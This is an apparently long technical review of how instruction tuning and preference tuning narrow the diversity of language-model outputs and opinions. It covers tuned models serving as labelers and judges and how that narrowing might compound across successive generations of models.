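Its solution is R = −ln π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −ln π is the model's entropy, so the new objective is expected reward plus entropy. In the two-position example, the objective is q ln 1.5 + H(q), up to a constant, where H is the entropy in nats. It is largest when the odds q/(1 − q) equal 1.5, so the model ends at 60/40 wherever it started. Standard RLHF gives the same result when β = 1 and the starting model gives every possible reply equal probability.

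The method produced gibberish when applied directly to text. Most possible token strings are meaningless, but the reward model has not learned to score them low enough to keep the entropy term from spreading the model's probability over them. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, was 2,344 with this method and about 7 with standard RLHF.

Xiao and colleagues used the entropy term only for replies that the starting model considered likely enough, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest. On Llama 2 7B with β = 1, this reduced the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's, measured over pairs of replies, from 2.23 to 1.57. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average reply grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

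The method was supposed to encourage variety, but the reported entropy of the replies fell from 1.05 to 0.79 while their agreement with the reward model improved. None of the tests used survey questions.

### The early dispute over OpenAI's models

Researchers disagreed about the role of RLHF before this theory existed. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer janus, compared OpenAI's davinci and text-davinci-002. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered that there is no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99 percent.

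Janus first attributed the narrowing in text-davinci-002 to RLHF. The post now opens with a correction, because several people with knowledge of the matter told janus that OpenAI had instead trained the model with a form of instruction tuning on highly rated samples.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from the AI safety company Conjecture, repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The collapse onto 97 did not reappear, and on four prompts that asked for numbers, no model consistently had the highest entropy. The post's explanation was that RLHF's KL penalty keeps a model's entropy near that of its starting model, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

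The tuning formula supports this argument only when β is large compared with the differences in reward. At β = 0.1, the penalty did not stop a model that started at 60/40 from reaching 99 percent. The penalty also preserves only the spread in the starting model, which may already have lost some of the base model's spread if it has been through instruction tuning.

Commenters on the post raised a different problem, that next-token entropy can miss sameness across whole texts. One recalled a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model might word each sentence in many ways, and so have high entropy at every step, while telling the same story every time. The post's author later added that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed lower entropy after RLHF.

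On OpinionQA, unlike in the random-number comparison, the RLHF model text-davinci-003 appeared to have a narrower opinion distribution than the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. OpenAI released no intermediate version, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of RLHF.

The correction also shows that the names of the steps can be misleading. If developers keep only highly rated replies as examples for instruction tuning, human preferences shape the model before preference tuning begins. Suppose raters split 60/40 and developers keep only the winning reply for each prompt. All the examples then take the majority position, and a model that copies them perfectly will do the same.

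### Measurements after each step

Some developers now publish a version of their model after each training step, so researchers can measure the loss of variety at each step. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) used the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Tuned models had a branching factor 2 to 5 times lower than base models overall, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

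When OLMo 2 models wrote stories, the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model fell by 42.3 percent at instruction tuning and 20.5 percent at DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO caused the larger drop, 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for instruction tuning.

They also tested a separate open pipeline. The branching factor was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after instruction tuning, and about 2.2 after either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. Iterative DPO, which collects new comparisons on the model's updated replies, preserved more of the spread than a single round of DPO.

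The branching factor measures variety of wording, which a model can lose while still expressing the same range of opinions. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues let a small tuned model supply single words whenever a large base model was unsure how to continue. Most of these words came near the start of a reply, and the base model's branching factor then fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning mainly teaches a model to open its replies with stock assistant phrases, which lead into predictable text that the base model could already produce.

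In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) removed most of the effect of wording by asking models for a single word. Each model answered 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", 20 times each. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the average entropy of the answers was 3.19 for the base model, 1.35 after instruction tuning, 1.15 after DPO and 1.09 after reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning also produced the largest drop in entropy for OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B.

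Some of this fall comes from learning to answer the question at all, because a base model may continue the text in some other way. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities that each model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 3.1 32B both ranked the most popular answer first in 68 percent of categories, but instruction tuning raised the average probability of that answer from 0.44 to 0.58.

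*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) found a similar sequence when models had to make random choices. Instruction tuning shifted a model to a distribution that the base model could already produce with the right prompt. Preference tuning then concentrated probability on that distribution's peaks.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* studies longer replies. It compares two lines of Olmo 3 7B that went through the same kinds of training steps with different data. The instruction-tuning examples for the Think line, which learns to reason before it answers, came from only two teacher models, while the data for the Instruct line came from several sources. The researchers generated 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and used numerical representations of the sentences to measure how much the replies differed in meaning.

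Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested models on factual questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each model answered each question ten times, and a program grouped similar answers into clusters. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1.0 percent of questions for the Qwen3-14B base model and 28.5 percent for its tuned version. Liu reports that diversity fell by a factor of 2.6 overall. The comparison covers only the start and end of tuning, so it doesn't show which step was responsible.

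To separate the steps, Liu used Zephyr, a tuned version of the open model Mistral 7B. The share of questions with a single cluster rose from 0.0 percent for the base model to 1.5 percent after instruction tuning and 4.0 percent after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse. But the increases are small. If the test had 200 questions, they would be three questions and then five. Tülu 3, which also went through DPO, ended at 0.5 percent. Entropy per token is stronger evidence for Liu's conclusion. It fell from 1.175 to 1.055 nats after instruction tuning and to 0.776 after DPO.

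The table compares these results. The percentages are relative to the base model, except that the story figures for OLMo 2 may be relative to the previous step.

| Model | Measure | Change at instruction tuning | Change at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor, stories | −42% | −21% |
| OLMo 2 13B (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor, stories | −15% | −26% |
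| Separate pipeline (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor, stories | −42% | −4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (Parikh) | Entropy of one-word answers | −58% | −6% |
| OLMo 3 7B (Parikh) | Entropy of one-word answers | −38% | −13% |
| Tülu 3 8B (Parikh) | Entropy of one-word answers | −25% | −1% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Difference in meaning between replies | −62% | −4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Difference in meaning between replies | −38% | −23% |
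| Zephyr (Liu) | Entropy per token, factual answers | −10% | −24% |

Instruction tuning had the larger effect in seven of the nine rows. The rows are not independent tests, since six come from the OLMo family. Step order also matters, because a model that has lost most of its variety in one step has little left to lose in the next. This may be why DPO removed so little from the Think line.

The two Olmo 3 lines also suggest that the data matter as much as the method. After instruction tuning, the Think line, trained on narrow examples from two teachers, had lost 62 percent of its variety, and the Instruct line, trained on broader examples, had lost 38 percent. The Instruct line started from the instruction-tuned Think model, so the broader data restored some of the variety that the narrow data had removed. By the end of training, the two lines had kept similar amounts of variety, 38 percent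 for Think and 34 percent for Instruct.

In a third line, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model and skipped the other two steps. The resulting model kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity. So optimizing for a reward does not always narrow a model's output, at least when the reward is mostly for things like correct mathematics and working code. Such a reward does little to favor one side of a political question, whereas raters' judgements might.

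### The evidence on opinions

None of the nine rows measures the distribution of opinion. The story and one-word-answer tasks measure free choices. Factual questions usually have a right answer, so a model that stops varying its answers to them may simply have become more reliable.

The Olmo 3 study's closest measure of opinion diversity used prompts on contested topics from the PRISM dataset, where the Think line lost 78 percent of its diversity. But in a separate test, its replies still tended to contradict one another, so the model may have been taking different positions in similar language, or just contradicting itself. The Instruct line's replies mostly stopped contradicting one another.

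Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions before and after tuning. Instruction tuning alone lowered the entropy of LLaMA's answers as much in the Tulu version as tuning with RLHF did in the Llama 2 models. In the Alpaca version, it lowered entropy far less. These results suggest that the spread of opinions can fall sharply without preference tuning. The difference between Tulu and Alpaca is again evidence that the training examples affect the size of the fall.

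In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the training step in a controlled experiment on OpinionQA questions. They chose questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They wrote 25 versions of each training question and built 11 sets of examples, in which the share of answers from one group ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

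Researchers trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B in five ways. One used instruction tuning alone, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that earn more reward than the rest. To measure a model's leaning, the researchers took the questions on which it gave either group's majority answer and calculated how often it sided with the first group. A model amplifies an imbalance if, for example, 70 percent of its training examples come from one group and it sides with that group more than 70 percent of the time.

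All five ways of training amplified the imbalance on the questions that the training had covered. Even instruction tuning alone did so, although its next-token loss rewards matching the examples, which would produce no amplification. The pattern remained when the researchers used the full answer distributions instead of only the most likely answers. Training that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least, although the theory suggests the opposite because GRPO maximizes a reward. Most of the amplification disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

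The researchers' explanation is that GRPO learns from differences between sampled answers, and a model that already gives nearly the same answer every time leaves it few differences to learn from. The earlier steps had used balanced examples, so a weak final step would leave the model near balance and give it a low amplification score. A low score doesn't mean that the model's answers are well spread, because a model that put 99 percent probability on the Democrats' answer to half of the questions and 99 percent on the Republicans' answer to the other half would look perfectly balanced. DPO made the models highly confident whatever the mixture of examples.

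A second experiment matches the tuning formula much better. The researchers took Llama 3.1 8B models that already leaned towards one party and trained them further on new mixtures. More instruction tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every model back to balance, but DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started. The formula predicts this DPO result because balanced preferences imply a reward gap of zero, and exp(0) = 1 leaves the old odds unchanged. DPO needed a clear majority of examples from the other party to bring a strongly partisan model back to balance.

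*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the positions that models take on value questions through training and found that instruction tuning set these positions, while preference tuning on widely used datasets hardly changed them. In those datasets, the preferred and rejected replies to a prompt express similar values, so the preference judgements carry little information about which position to take. When the researchers built datasets in which the two replies expressed very different values, preference tuning did override the earlier positions.

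Both instruction tuning and preference tuning therefore narrow the distribution. Mathematically, preference tuning can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity, and in OLMo 2 13B and Zephyr it removed more variety than instruction tuning did. In most of the other pipelines, instruction tuning removed more, and it was enough by itself to narrow answers to opinion questions. Both steps use training data in which one reply stands for everyone's. None of these studies measured the entropy of survey answers after every step of a released model's training, so how much each step contributes to the narrowing of opinions is still unknown.

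## What labels a tuned model gives

AI labelers are mostly tuned models, so narrowing could affect the data that later models learn from. A model that puts 97 percent of its probability on one answer to an opinion question may do the same when choosing between two replies that take opposite sides of that question, even when the public is split 60/40. This is an inference from survey results, and researchers have tested only parts of it.

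Judging which of two replies is better differs from stating an opinion, because replies also differ in accuracy, clarity and length. When people would agree on the better reply, a confident label is correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged the same pairs of replies. The raters disagreed on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, mostly because of personal taste rather than mistakes. Length was a cause of 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. None of the ten causes the paper lists is a difference of political or moral opinion, though disputes over when a model should refuse come close.

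### The labeler in Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a base model as its standard labeler. The model being trained wrote two replies to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The labeler then chose between the two after seeing some worked examples and one of 16 principles picked at random. The researchers rescaled the probabilities it gave the two answer letters to add up to 1, which produced a soft label, a preference recorded as a probability instead of a single choice. These labels covered only harmlessness, and 135,296 human comparisons covered helpfulness.

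Soft labels gave much better results than hard labels of 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the base model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning they roughly matched how often the labeler was right. They checked the calibration on comparisons whose correct answers they had already decided, so the test does not show whether the labeler would give 0.6 to a reply that 60 percent of the public prefers.

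In a second version, the labeler reasoned in writing before it chose. The researchers switched to a model tuned with RLHF for helpfulness, which wrote better reasoning. The reasoning usually named the preferred option, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1, and models trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20 and 80 percent helped slightly, but a range of 40 to 60 percent helped more and was used for the main results.

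This evidence doesn't show that tuning caused the labeler's overconfidence, because the researchers changed the model and added reasoning at the same time, and they attribute the overconfidence to the reasoning. Limiting labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 also removes information. If nearly every label is close to 0 or 1, nearly every one becomes 0.4 or 0.6, whether the public would have split 55/45 or 95/5.

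### Why later labelers are tuned models

Base models are hard to use as labelers. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested whether base and instruction-tuned judges could tell real texts from the same texts with their words shuffled. A base model with 12 billion parameters gave a wide spread of scores but failed the test in all three tasks, so the spread was little use for labeling. Its tuned version passed.

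*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percent, but it also raised calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 13.1 percent. Putting the questions in a chat format raised the error further, to 15.8 percent above that of the base models.

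A more recent pipeline uses several models in place of the single labeler. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs of replies and trained eight reward models on 26 million of them. In the first stage, people labeled some pairs, and a group of strong language models labeled others after seeing similar pairs with human labels. Each model judged each pair several times, with the replies in random order, and the researchers merged the verdicts within each model and then across models. The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. The researchers kept the existing labels that a reward model from the first stage confidently agreed with.

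The merged label is a single winner, so disagreement among the labelers is lost. The pipeline also treats the reward model's uncertainty as a weakness. When the current reward model gives the human-labeled winner a probability p above 0.5, the pipeline finds 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, for further labeling. If a question divides people 60/40 and the reward model correctly gives 0.6, the pipeline finds four more pairs, compared with one if the model gives 0.97.

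### Confidence on pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test of the inference. They gave a language model the judging prompt from Chatbot Arena's Arena-Hard benchmark and counted how often it picked a winner rather than declaring a tie. The table groups the response pairs by how the human raters had voted.

| Human raters | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
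|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better reply | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner less often when people saw little difference between the replies. But on MultiPref, it named a winner as often when people disagreed about which reply was better as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it did so somewhat less often when people disagreed, but not when they disagreed strongly. The study did not include a base model, so it does not show that tuning caused this.

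Reward models trained on human judgements also failed to detect disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two responses' rewards identified the pairs people disagreed on. Every standard reward model did slightly worse than chance, even when trained on each rater's vote instead of the majority vote. A developer who replaced the AI labeler with people would therefore still lose the disagreement if the reward model could not represent it.

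When people disagreed about whether a reply that complied with a request was better than one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant reply in 68 percent of cases and the refusal in 18 percent. A consistent lean like this matters more for training than confidence alone, because random errors would partly cancel out over many pairs.

A model acting as a judge can be almost as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested models that judged which of two texts was more relevant to a search query. On one test set, Gemma's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. Between 24 and 45 percent of verdicts, depending on the model, reversed when the texts were shown in the opposite order. In about three quarters of those reversals, the model was more than 95 percent confident both times. Averaging the two verdicts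 in these cases would give a result close to 50/50, which looks like divided opinion but comes only from the order of the texts.

Overconfidence is not inevitable in a tuned labeler, since other judges' probabilities do track human disagreement. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the model gpt-6-luna judged which of two answers a student with a given profile would prefer. The researchers made the same comparisons themselves and agreed with one another on 55 percent of those that were hardest for the model and 82 percent of those where its probability was highest. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) found that prompting alone left judges' probabilities far from human preference distributions, while further training on human preferences brought them much closer.

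Sampling a tuned model repeatedly recovers only a little of people's disagreement. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four tuned models to label the emotion in each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. The rank correlation between the entropy of each model's labels and that of the human labels was between 0.20 and 0.24, so the models' answers varied slightly more on comments that divided people. A much smaller model trained on human labels reached 0.47.

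Reward models link survey opinions to judgements of replies more directly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven reward models to score every answer to 493 OpinionQA questions, then turned the scores into opinion distributions. The models were similar in which groups they matched best. On average, these were people from the American South and people with less education, with people earning under $30,000 also ranking high. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attributed the low-income group's match with base models to the even spread of its answers, which may explain Elle's result too. The spread of a reward model's distribution also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward sharpens the distribution without changing which answer ranks first.

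When training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the size of the reward gap determines how far the model moves. Elle's argument that only the ranking of rewards matters for training holds for a model that maximizes reward alone.

### Scores that pile up around 8

In some pipelines, the labeler gives a score instead of choosing between two replies. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores given by the base and tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. On a scale from 0 to 9, the models scored translations in seven language pairs and grammatical corrections in three datasets. The researchers averaged ten sampled scores for each text.

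The base models' scores varied from one model and language pair to another. The tuned models' scores clustered heavily around 8, even though the human scores were distributed differently in each dataset. Sato and colleagues measured this concentration with kurtosis, which is about 0 for a bell curve and rises when most scores form a sharp peak and a few lie far from it.

For English-to-German translations, tuning raised the kurtosis of Gemma's scores from 0.27 to 128. Scores would have roughly the same kurtosis as the tuned model's if about one translation in 130 got a 7 and all the others got an 8. The table also shows the correlation between the models' scores and people's, and on how many of the ten datasets each measure rose with tuning.

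| Model | Kurtosis, English to German, base → tuned | Correlation with people, English to German, base → tuned | Datasets where kurtosis rose | Datasets where correlation rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.27 → 128.17 | 0.33 → 0.08 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 → 52.92 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.53 → 21.05 | 0.33 → 0.35 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.53 → 4.21 | 0.33 → 0.38 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

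The paper gives two values for the tuned Qwen model, 21.05 in one place and 4.21 in two others. The 21.05 is identical to Llama's value, so it is probably a copying error.

Sato and colleagues conclude that tuning causes the concentration, but their evidence is less consistent than the English-to-German results suggest. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammatical corrections but in only 15 of 28 on translations. For Nepali and Sinhala, it rose only in Gemma. Kurtosis is also an imperfect measure of narrowing because it can fall when scores gather on two values instead of one.

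Tuned models still agreed with people better than base models did in 32 of the 40 comparisons, probably because base models often failed to follow the instructions and gave nearly random scores. But sharper peaks came with worse agreement (the correlation between kurtosis and accuracy was −0.60). Raising the temperature spread out the scores without making them more accurate. Changing the scale sometimes helped. For example, scoring from 1 to 100 raised the tuned Gemma's correlation with people from 0.08 to 0.14 on English-to-German translations.

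The results cover numerical scores, and the researchers leave rankings to future work. The two formats could distort preference data in opposite ways: scoring could hide a difference that people may see, as when a labeler gives both replies an 8, while ranking could exaggerate a slight difference, as when it puts 97 percent on one reply.

### Whether several labelers help

If confident labelers favour different replies, their combined votes could reveal that a question is divisive. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found some evidence of this. They replicated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Three researchers and 13 tuned models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same instructions to every text.

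Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), measures disagreement between the models, where p is the share of models that gave a text the label. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies with more reliable human coding, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three human coders agreed and 0.250 on texts where they did not. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

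A value of 0.250 is about what an 11 to 2 vote among the 13 models would give. Three people who disagree about a yes-or-no label always split 2 to 1, which gives 0.44. The models seem less divided than the people, though three people from a population that mostly agrees can also split 2 to 1 by chance. The task was to classify texts by a written rule, and models that disagree about how to apply a rule might still prefer the same reply.

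Adding copies of one model helps much less. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, asked tuned models to choose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA and measured how often repeated runs made the same mistakes. For N runs whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent answers they are worth is

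N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) ρ)

For Tülu 3 8B, ρ was 0.56 after instruction tuning and 0.80 after DPO, so ten runs were equivalent to about 1.7 independent answers before DPO and 1.2 after it. For the 70B model, ρ rose from 0.47 to 0.75. DPO appears to make a model repeat its errors more consistently, at least on questions with a right answer. Mixing models from four developers lowered ρ to 0.40, which makes ten answers equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

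Panels of different judges have the same limit because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, compared with less than 0.1 percent if their errors had been independent. On RewardBench, where judges choose between a preferred and a rejected reply, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were more closely correlated between two judges with the same training but different random seeds than between different models.

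Judges that all disagree with a person are not necessarily all wrong. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three judges all disagreed with a user's vote on 15.8 percent of comparisons, against 3.5 percent expected by chance. Each comparison had only one vote, so the paper cautions that some users may have preferred a reply that most people would consider worse. Those minority preferences are the ones that matter for the question of narrowing, and adding more judges would not have represented them.

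A majority vote also discards information about how divided a panel was, since a vote of 11 to 2 is recorded only as a single winner. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgements of replies that contain advertising, judges could choose either reply or a tie, and a majority vote of eight judges matched human labels only about half the time. The majority vote did worse than a single Qwen3-8B judge tuned with DPO on human preferences.

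### From 97 percent to the next model

The 60/40 example shows how narrow labels would affect the next model. Raters who split 60/40 imply a reward gap of about 0.41. A labeler that prefers the majority position 97 percent of the time implies a gap of ln(0.97/0.03), or about 3.48. The table uses the tuning formula for the optimum to give the result of standard RLHF at β = 1 for a model that starts at 60/40.

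| Source of the labels | Label for the majority position | Reward gap | Majority position after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 60% | 0.41 | 69% |
| One tuned labeler | 97% | 3.48 | 98% |
| Average of 13 labelers, two of which put 97% on the minority position | 83% | 1.55 | 88% |
| One labeler, limited to 20–80% | 80% | 1.39 | 86% |
| One labeler, limited to 40–60% | 60% | 0.41 | 69% |

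The objective that Xiao and colleagues designed to prevent preference collapse doesn't solve this problem, because it would preserve the labeler's distribution rather than the public's. Like the labeler, the model would give the majority position 97 percent of the time. The entropy of its answers would be 0.19 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for the public.

The last row matches the public only by coincidence. With the same limit, the label would also be 60 percent if the public were split 90/10 or 51/49. If the labeler preferred the minority position, the label for the majority position would be 40 percent. Without a limit, a labeler that put 97 percent on the minority position would move a 60/40 model to about 4 percent on the majority position.

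This assumes that the labeler's confidence depends on which side a reply takes. If it depends on the order of the replies, shuffling brings the average label to 50 percent, the reward gap is zero and tuning leaves the model's 60/40 split unchanged. If it depends on clarity or length, the effects on the two sides cancel out unless one side's replies are usually better written. The labeler narrows the next model's opinions only when it favours the same side over many pairs. Testing this would mean giving the base and tuned versions of a model equally well-written replies on opposite sides of survey questions and comparing the labels they give with the public's answers, which none of these studies did.

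## Effects over successive generations of models

A tuned model that judges replies helps to train a later model, which may then judge replies itself. If each model passed on a slightly narrower distribution of opinion than the one it learned from, a minority view could disappear after several generations even though no single step removed much of it. No published experiment appears to track the distribution of opinion through such a chain. The evidence comes from theory, experiments on other kinds of output, and a few released models.

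### A toy model of repeated labeling

In a toy example with invented numbers, the public splits 60/40 over a proposal, and a base model has learned that split. In each generation, developers tune this same base model on preference labels from the previous generation's tuned model. The base model supplies the labels for the first generation.

The calculation is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because the tuning formula then adds where it would otherwise multiply. The base model's log-odds for the majority position are ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the labeler's log-odds are xₙ, its labels imply a reward gap of xₙ, and the next model ends up at

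xₙ₊₁ = ln 1.5 + xₙ/β

This assumes that a labeler favours a position as often as it takes that position in its own answers. For example, a model that supports the proposal in 69 percent of its own answers would also pick the supporting reply 69 percent of the time. The table gives the majority position's share in each generation.

| β | Base model | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Eventually |
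|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 65% | 67% | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 77% | 94% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |

At β = 2, each model takes on half of its labeler's log-odds. Each generation's addition is half the previous one (0.203, 0.101, 0.051 and so on), so the majority share levels off at 69 percent. At β = 1, each model takes on all of its labeler's log-odds, and every generation adds another 0.405. For any β above 1, the log-odds level off at 0.405 × β/(β − 1), but when β is only just above 1, that limit is near unanimity (98.9 percent at β = 1.1).

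*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes RLHF as raising a population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power, which corresponds to β = 0.1 or 0.01. At these values, the first generation of tuning removes nearly all the variety in opinions, leaving almost nothing for later generations to remove. Compounding across generations matters most when each round narrows opinions so little that it seems harmless.

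Starting each generation from the base model limits the narrowing. If developers instead kept tuning the previous generation, its log-odds would carry over in full and grow by a factor of 1 + 1/β each time, for any β. At β = 2, the majority share would go from 60 percent to 65, 71 and then 80 percent over three generations, and would keep rising toward 100 percent.

The assumption about the labeler matters just as much. Suppose its log-odds when choosing between replies are k times its log-odds when stating an opinion. The recursion becomes xₙ₊₁ = ln 1.5 + (k/β) xₙ, and the share levels off short of unanimity only if k is smaller than β. A labeler that mostly rewards clarity has a small k. At k = 0, its choices don't depend on the position a reply takes, and every generation stays at 60/40. If the labeler is more decisive about replies than about its own opinions, k is above 1, and at k =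 2 even the chain with β = 2 would approach unanimity. Nobody seems to have measured k.

Human labels also limit how large the majority share can grow. If people supply half of the labels in every generation, at their usual 60/40 split, the majority share at β = 1 settles at 76 percent. If they supply only a tenth, it settles at 93 percent. Human labels have less effect when tuning is stronger. At β = 0.5, the majority share reaches about 95 percent even if people supply half of the labels.

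### Training on text that a model wrote

A tuned model's output can also become examples for a later model's instruction tuning, or enter a later model's pretraining data through the web. In both cases the later model learns by predicting tokens, which does not inherently push it towards majority opinions, but a finite sample of the tuned model's output can still leave out less common ones.

Suppose a model takes some position 1 percent of the time and writes 100 examples to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the position, and a successor that matched the examples perfectly would never express it. A position with a 40 percent share is almost certain to appear, but its share of the examples might be 35 or 45 percent, and the next generation starts from that share. Averaged over many chains of models, the product of the two sides' shares falls by 1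 percent per generation, so a 60/40 split erodes slowly, while a rare position can disappear in one generation.

Model collapse is the decline of models trained on their own output. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) summarizes early work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) and others, which found that the tails of the distribution disappear first and quality declines afterwards. These results concern the range and quality of model output. A survey question with four options hardly has tails in this sense, although an opinion held by 1 percent of people is in the tail.

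Later work found that the outcome depends on what happens to the old data. According to the same summary, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) avoided collapse by adding each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) trained each generation on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data and got a slow, gradual degradation. The difference may arise because the human share of the accumulated data shrinks. If each generation adds as much text as people originally wrote, that share falls to a tenth after nine generations. A model trained on all the data still gets all the human text, but a fixed-size sample contains less of it each time.

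Restarting from the base model does not prevent a loss of variety in this kind of training. *Break Step* (2026) had a model continue 4,200 short openings from Wikipedia text, used a quality filter to keep 2,100 of the continuations, and tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them to produce the next generation. Only text passed between generations, as only labels do in the toy model. In runs that replayed the same random seed, models with 1 to 4 billion parameters lost variety of vocabulary at different speeds. StableLM-2-1.6B was among the fastest and SmolLM2-1.7B was the slowest. The study measured vocabulary rather than opinions, and a model that repeats its vocabulary can still take both sides of a question.

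The number of suppliers may matter too. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* cites an experiment by Hodel and West (2025), who divided a fixed body of text among models that each trained on their own part, and found that collapse came faster with fewer models. It also cites Vu and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained repeatedly on each other's output converge. These findings are a reason for concern if a few tuned models write or label most of the data the industry uses, but neither experiment included a labeler.

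A model can also influence later generations through people who write with its help, if a later model trains on what they wrote. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) analyzes this loop mathematically. Retraining does not by itself force uniformity, as long as each writer keeps some pull towards their own preference. Suppose 60 percent of people support a proposal and argue for it in 90 percent of what they write, while the other 40 percent oppose it and argue for it in 15 percent. Overall, 60 percent of the text is in favour. If everyone moves halfway towards a model that matches this share, supporters drop to 75 percent and opponents rise to 37.5 percent. The total is still 60 percent, so the retrained model's overall distribution does not narrow, but the difference between the two groups has halved, which a measure of the total alone would miss.

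### Keeping only the preferred output

When developers train on a model's own replies, they usually keep only those that score well, and this selection favours majority opinions. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) analyzed a loop in which a model produces several candidates, a chooser picks one according to a reward, and the next model learns to reproduce the chosen outputs. They proved that repeated selection with the same reward eventually concentrates the model on the outputs with the highest reward.

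The two-position example shows how this happens with human raters and no AI labeler. A model that is split 60/40 writes two replies to each prompt. Both replies support the proposal 36 percent of the time, both oppose it 16 percent of the time, and the other 48 percent of pairs are mixed. Raters choose the supporting reply in 60 percent of the mixed pairs, which adds 28.8 points. Supporting replies therefore make up 64.8 percent of the chosen replies, and a model that copies these perfectly starts the next round with that share. The next two rounds raise it to 69 and then 74 percent.

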